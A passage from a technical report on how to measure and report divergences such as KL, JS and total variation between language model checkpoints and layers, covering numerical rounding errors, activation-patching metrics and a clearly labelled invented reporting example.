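This is better evidence of a causal link than a comparison of finished models, because only the penalty varied. It shows that a KL penalty preserves the original model's behaviour, good and bad. As the penalty grew, it also undid some of the improvements. Even at the highest strength, the researchers could confirm that only 46 of the 112 scores had stayed within 5 points of the original.

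An index that combines several kinds of drift can miss the same distinction. In *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model repeatedly revised its own answers while an index tracked changes in their meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical distribution. On questions that test truthfulness, the index averaged 0.35, below its alarm threshold of 0.44, yet across 63 tasks the researchers counted 170 violations of their rules, including 91 fabrications. The paper is weak evidence, since it contradicts itself about how many tasks converged (27.5 per cent in one place and 91.5 in another). But the result is easy to understand, because a model that fabricates at the start can keep fabricating without drifting.

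Measurements aimed at one behaviour may be more informative than a general divergence. Elcock and colleagues took pairs of examples that differed in a single respect, such as whether the model refused, and measured the distance between the average hidden states of the two sides. After training, changes in this distance correlated with changes in the corresponding behaviour for all seven concepts they tested, with absolute correlations between 0.57 and 0.95. However, a smaller distance went with worse behaviour for refusal and better behaviour for power-seeking, so a monitor would have to be calibrated separately for each concept. The data also include several checkpoints from the same training runs, so the correlations are less certain than they look. They didn't test whether KL on the same prompts would have predicted the behaviour equally well.

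## What should a report of such a comparison state?

To interpret a divergence of 0.02 nats, readers need to know which models and prompts it was measured on and in which direction it was computed. No agreed standard exists for reporting these details, so the conventions below are proposals. Each is meant to prevent a failure found in published work or in a worked example.

### Matching the measure to the question

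The question should determine the measure, because the common divergences respond to different kinds of change.

| Question | Proposed measure | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Does a layer preserve the input token? | The input token's probability and rank in the layer's readout | nostalgebraist had to revise a claim about GPT-2's input that rested only on distance from the output |
| How close is a layer to the final output? | KL(final ‖ layer), with JS or total variation beside it | In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, KL and JS gave correlations of opposite sign |
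| How much has behaviour changed overall? | Total variation or JS | KL(base ‖ new) keeps growing after a token has, in effect, disappeared |
| Does the new model do things the base model found unlikely? | KL(new ‖ base) | KL(base ‖ new) hardly registers a rare token that becomes common |
| Has the new model lost behaviour? | KL(base ‖ new) | KL(new ‖ base) hardly registers a token the new model has dropped |
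| How long or indirect is the path through the layers? | A true metric, such as Fisher–Rao distance between readouts or angular CKA between hidden states | The KL from start to finish can exceed the sum of the steps |
| Do two models share the same linear structure? | Logit distance, with canonical correlation or the accuracy of a linear classifier | Nielsen and colleagues built models with almost identical outputs and unrelated hidden states |

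Whether to measure overall change with total variation or JS is open to argument. Total variation is easier to explain, but JS gives more weight to rare tokens. The two ranked models A and B differently, so a developer should choose a divergence before measuring anything.

A report should plot both KL(final ‖ layer) and JS so that readers can see when either is misleading. A few positions can dominate the average KL, while JS is bounded but can saturate in early layers.

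The last row pairs two measures because the guarantee that Nielsen and colleagues prove for logit distance may be too weak to be useful for a large language model. For a single input, logit distance equals the Aitchison distance, which statisticians use for data made up of proportions. Logit distance tends to grow with vocabulary size, so a report should state that size.

### What to state

Whatever the measure, a reader needs to know:

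- both objects, down to the exact checkpoint, and the order of the arguments, because authors use "forward" and "reverse" for opposite directions
- the readout, and whether both sides share it, because a new lens can change a depth curve by itself
- the prompts, and which model wrote the tokens before each prediction, because token-level KL values add up to the KL between responses only if the model in the first argument wrote them
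- the base of the logarithm, the software and the numerical precision
- any smoothing or truncation, because a probability floor can determine the height of a curve
- the mean and the upper percentiles, per token or per response, because a few tokens can carry most of a change
- a noise floor and a known large change, measured in the same way
- the uncertainty, with whole prompts or training runs as the unit
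- the rates of named harmful events, measured directly, because even a small divergence allows a very rare event to become thousands of times as common
- whether the conclusion survives the other measures.

Naming the objects being compared matters most when a study involves more than two models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains a model so that fewer of its components carry a behaviour, then measures KL between the resulting circuit and the trained model. A low value doesn't show that the circuit matches the original model, so the paper compares those two separately. The exact checkpoint also matters for a safety claim. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting AI evaluations that includes whether the results came from a different version than the one released.

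Software can change the result even when the formula is the same. The KL between nearly identical models is tiny, but the usual formula computes it by adding much larger positive and negative terms, so rounding errors can exceed the result. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured these errors by comparing Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with copies that stored its weights in 8 bits instead of 16. For the two closest copies, PyTorch's KL loss function understated the mean KL(original ‖ copy) by 19.0 and 4.4 per cent, and it returned negative values for 30 and 12 per cent of tokens. Setting negative values to zero, as is usually advised, does not correct the errors in the positive values.

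These errors can also reverse a ranking. Yang and colleagues stored one layer at a time in 8 bits to find which layers affected the output most. The PyTorch function gave a negative mean KL for 24 of the 28 layers and put 19 of the 378 pairs of layers in the wrong order. When they calculated KL directly from the logits, with a formula that adds only non-negative terms, every pair was in the right order. Correcting the function without changing its inputs did not help much, because the 16-bit probabilities it received already contained rounding errors. Researchers who compare similar checkpoints should therefore calculate KL from the logits.

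Rounding can create zeros too. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that very small softmax probabilities become exactly zero even in 64-bit arithmetic, which made KL infinite for models such as Pythia-160M. The researchers left KL out of their main results but say their KL experiments did not lead to different conclusions. Dropping infinite values could remove the positions where two models differ most, so researchers should report how many there were and what they did with them.

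The documentation of llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models, shows why percentiles are useful. Its developers use KL to check how much a model changes when they store its weights less precisely. In a sample output from the program's *llama perplexity* tool, the original and compressed models agree on the most likely token 91.9 per cent of the time, and the median change in a token's probability is only −0.024 percentage points. But for one token in a thousand the probability falls by at least 56 points, and in the worst case it falls by almost 99. The documentation also warns against comparing these figures directly with those of other projects, because they depend strongly on implementation details.

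This is one reason to measure the noise floor and the large change with the same code and prompts as the main comparison. Yang and colleagues measured a noise floor by running one model with and without its cache of earlier attention results. KL was about 0.00000000008 nats with 32-bit numbers, 0.000018 with one 16-bit format (FP16), and 0.0011 with another (BF16) that stores fewer digits. The 16-bit values are far below the 0.11 to 0.12 nats that Chodavarapu and Xu reported. The two studies used different models, but the gap supports the suspicion that most of the larger figure came from comparing runs on different text. For the large change, a developer could use the step from a pretrained model to its first chat version.

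The details of direct tests for harm may be dangerous to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, recommends leaving sensitive details out of the public report and giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute. The developer then includes a statement from that body in the public report. The same arrangement would let a developer publish how often a model produced a harmful response without publishing the prompts or the responses.

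### One primary measure or several

A developer who chooses the measure after seeing the results can often make an update look smaller than it is. Suppose the developer of models A and B wants to release B. It could truthfully report that B is closer to the base model than A is by total variation, and omit that B is further away by KL(model ‖ base). Fixing one primary measure in advance prevents this, but that measure may be insensitive to the change that matters.

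Researchers who use activation patching have faced the same choice. Activation patching means running a model on two prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and copying some activations from the first run into the second. If the model then answers "Paris", the copied activations probably carried the information that led to that answer.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested whether the measure of success affects the conclusion. They patched feed-forward activations in GPT-2 XL and compared the total effect at the last token of the subject's name with the total at its middle tokens. The effect at the last token was 4.33 times as large when measured by the probability of the right answer, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's.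 When they corrupted the second prompt with random noise instead of naming another landmark, the ratio was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the two measures disagreed about which tokens mattered more.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why this happens. Probability depends exponentially on the logit, so the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probability also can't fall below zero. In another of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, on GPT-2 Small, the right answer had an average probability of only 0.03 before patching, so no component could lower the average by more than 0.03. As a result, only one of two attention heads known to work against the right answer could be detected using probability, while both were detected using logit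 difference and KL(original output ‖ patched output).

A report should state how the model was disturbed as well as which measure was used. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, removed components of GPT-2 Small by replacing their activations with a constant. For the median component, the least damaging constant caused 11 per cent of the damage that zero did, by the same measure. A reader who knows the measure but not the replacement could misjudge a component's importance by a factor of nine.

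*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) makes the strongest case for a single default. Its method removes a model's connections one at a time and keeps each removal that barely raises KL(model ‖ circuit). The paper calls KL the "least flawed" of the measures tried. On a task where the model must identify who received an object, KL was much better than the task's own measure at recovering the circuit that earlier researchers had found (0.869 against 0.589, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But another search method in the same study did better on this task with the task's own measure (0.836 against 0.789 with KL), so the best default depends partly on the search method.

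Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most when measures disagree, although Heimersheim also co-wrote the paper that recommends KL. The better measure depends on the task. An automatic search needs a measure that penalises overshooting as well as undershooting. When Conmy and colleagues set an early version of their method to maximise logit difference, the value varied from 1.5 to 5.0 within one run, while the known circuit's value was 3.55. A person studying one behaviour would rather ignore unrelated changes in the output, which KL includes. However, a patch that only damages the model can increase logit difference by lowering the wrong answer's logit.

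Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing many measures, because each takes little extra compute once the model has run, and they regard agreement among them as stronger evidence than any single result. This is good advice for exploration, but forward KL, reverse KL, JS and Fisher–Rao distance nearly always agree on small changes, so matching results from all four may amount to one piece of evidence. Total variation, a high percentile or a direct test of behaviour would complement KL better than another divergence of the same family.

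Reporting everything also has a drawback. Eight measures on five sets of prompts, with three summaries of each, would give readers 120 numbers. Most readers would rely on the few that the developer repeated in the report's summary, so the developer would still be selecting results, though less obviously.

In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) removed groups of attention heads from small language models and compared the effects on loss, accuracy and the correct token's logit with those of removing random groups. For one group in Pythia 1B, loss rose by only 1.95 standard deviations more than the random average, but the correct token's logit fell by 52.5 standard deviations more than the average. Xu proposes first checking that all three measures moved in the harmful direction, then treating the logit as primary, accuracy as support and loss as a conservative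 minimum.

The first check matters because, in a third model, the fall in the logit relative to random groups was 2.97 standard deviations, larger than for two groups that passed, yet removing the group improved the model's loss. However, Xu chose this order after seeing the results of the same five tests, and says that it is not "a settled recommendation".

Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering Amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, offer a more complete precedent. They skipped one layer at a time in checkpoints from several points in pretraining and measured the change in next-token predictions, mainly by the share of positions where the top-ranked token changed. In two of the models they added JS, with KL(intact ‖ bypassed), the increase in loss and the decrease in the gap between the top two logits as checks.

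| Measure | Increase in average effect during training, Pythia-160M | Correlation between early and late layer order, Pythia-160M | The same correlation, OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked token changed | 0.079 | 0.903 | 0.785 |
| JS | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.766 |
| KL(intact ‖ bypassed) | 0.249 | 0.891 | 0.787 |
| Loss on the actual next token | 0.250 | 0.879 | 0.705 |
| Gap between top two logits | 0.107 | 0.430 | 0.547 |

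Skipping a layer became more damaging during Pythia's training by all five measures and in all six training runs. The conclusion that layers keep their order of importance is less secure, because it holds strongly for four measures but much more weakly for the gap between logits. Readers can see this difference because Tao and colleagues published the results for all five measures. They also give the base of the logarithm and the numerical precision, and they calculate Pythia's margins of error by resampling training runs. They had only one run for OLMo, so its margins of error describe variation across texts.

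Another of their experiments shows that planning a measure in advance isn't enough. They applied disturbances of matched size to the later layers at an early and a late checkpoint, and planned to average JS over four sizes. In Pythia the average fell from 0.0290 to 0.0264, but JS rose for the smallest disturbances. Readers can't see that rise in the planned average and know about it only because the paper also gives the result for each size.

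A reasonable compromise is to report one primary measure, chosen in advance, and two or three others that could fail in different ways. The complete results can go in a public data file. Before measuring, the developer should write down what it will conclude if the measures disagree. If they disagree on a safety judgement, the cautious rule is to say that the conclusion depends on the measure and to act on the less reassuring result.

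A developer can keep the plan private at first by publishing only its hash, a short code computed from the text. Anyone can later check that the code still matches the plan. *Evaluation Cards* lists such hashes among the things a report should mention. Plans sometimes turn out to be wrong, and a developer should be free to change them openly. Tao and colleagues had to replace a test of numerical reproducibility that their first evaluation failed, and they documented the new test before collecting fresh data.

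### An invented example

The models and results in this example are invented. A developer has fine-tuned a chat model on customer-service conversations and wants to know whether the update added behaviour that was unlikely under the old checkpoint.

| Item | Entry in the invented report |
|---|---|
| Objects | New checkpoint (step 2,000 of fine-tuning) and old checkpoint (the current public model) |
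| Primary measure | KL(new ‖ old), fixed before measurement in a plan with a public hash |
| Companions | KL(old ‖ new), JS and total variation |
| Readout | Each model's own final softmax; no comparison of hidden states |
| Prompts | 2,000 customer requests, one response to each, 200 tokens long on average |
| Preceding tokens | From the model in the first argument of each KL; from the new model for JS and total variation |
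| Sampling | From the full distribution, without truncation |
| Arithmetic | Natural logarithms; calculation from logits in 32-bit precision over the whole vocabulary; no smoothing and no infinite values |
| Uncertainty | 95 per cent interval from resampling whole prompts |
| If measures disagree | Call the conclusion dependent on the measure and repeat the full safety tests |

The developer makes three further comparisons as anchors. One compares the new checkpoint run with its cache to the same checkpoint run without it. Another compares a checkpoint from a repeat of the fine-tuning, using a different random seed, to the new checkpoint. The last compares the old checkpoint to the pretrained model it came from, as a known large change. All values are per-token averages unless marked otherwise, and "first" and "second" follow the order in each column heading.

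| Measure | New, old | Cached, uncached | Repeat run, new | Old, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(first ‖ second) | 0.020 | 0.00002 | 0.006 | 0.35 |
| KL(first ‖ second), 99th percentile | 0.45 | 0.0003 | 0.11 | 4.1 |
| KL(second ‖ first) | 0.012 | 0.00002 | 0.006 | 0.28 |
| JS | 0.0042 | 0.000005 | 0.0014 | 0.055 |
| Total variation | 0.031 | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.17 |

The interval for the primary measure runs from 0.0185 to 0.0215 nats per token. The total over an average response is 4.0 nats.

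The developer also sends each checkpoint 1,000 requests for a phishing email. Reviewers find a usable email in 4 of the old checkpoint's responses (0.4 per cent, interval 0.2 to 1.0) and 19 of the new one's (1.9 per cent, interval 1.2 to 2.9).

| Wording the numbers permit | Wording they do not permit |
|---|---|
| "On customer requests, the update changed next-token predictions more than a repeat training run did, and far less than the original chat training did. All four measures agree." | "The update barely changed the model." |
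| "The share of phishing requests that produced a usable email rose from 0.4 to 1.9 per cent." | "A divergence of 0.02 nats shows that the update is safe." |
| "We did not compare hidden states." | "The model still works the same way internally." |

"Barely changed" is wrong because 4.0 nats over a response is enough to raise the probability of an event from 1.8 per cent under the old checkpoint to 100 per cent under the new one. The claim about safety fails for two reasons. The developer measured the 0.02 nats on customer requests, so that figure is not evidence about phishing requests. Even on phishing requests, a rise from 0.4 to 1.9 per cent can require as little as 0.015 nats over a whole response, which is less than this update's average of 0.02 nats for a single token.
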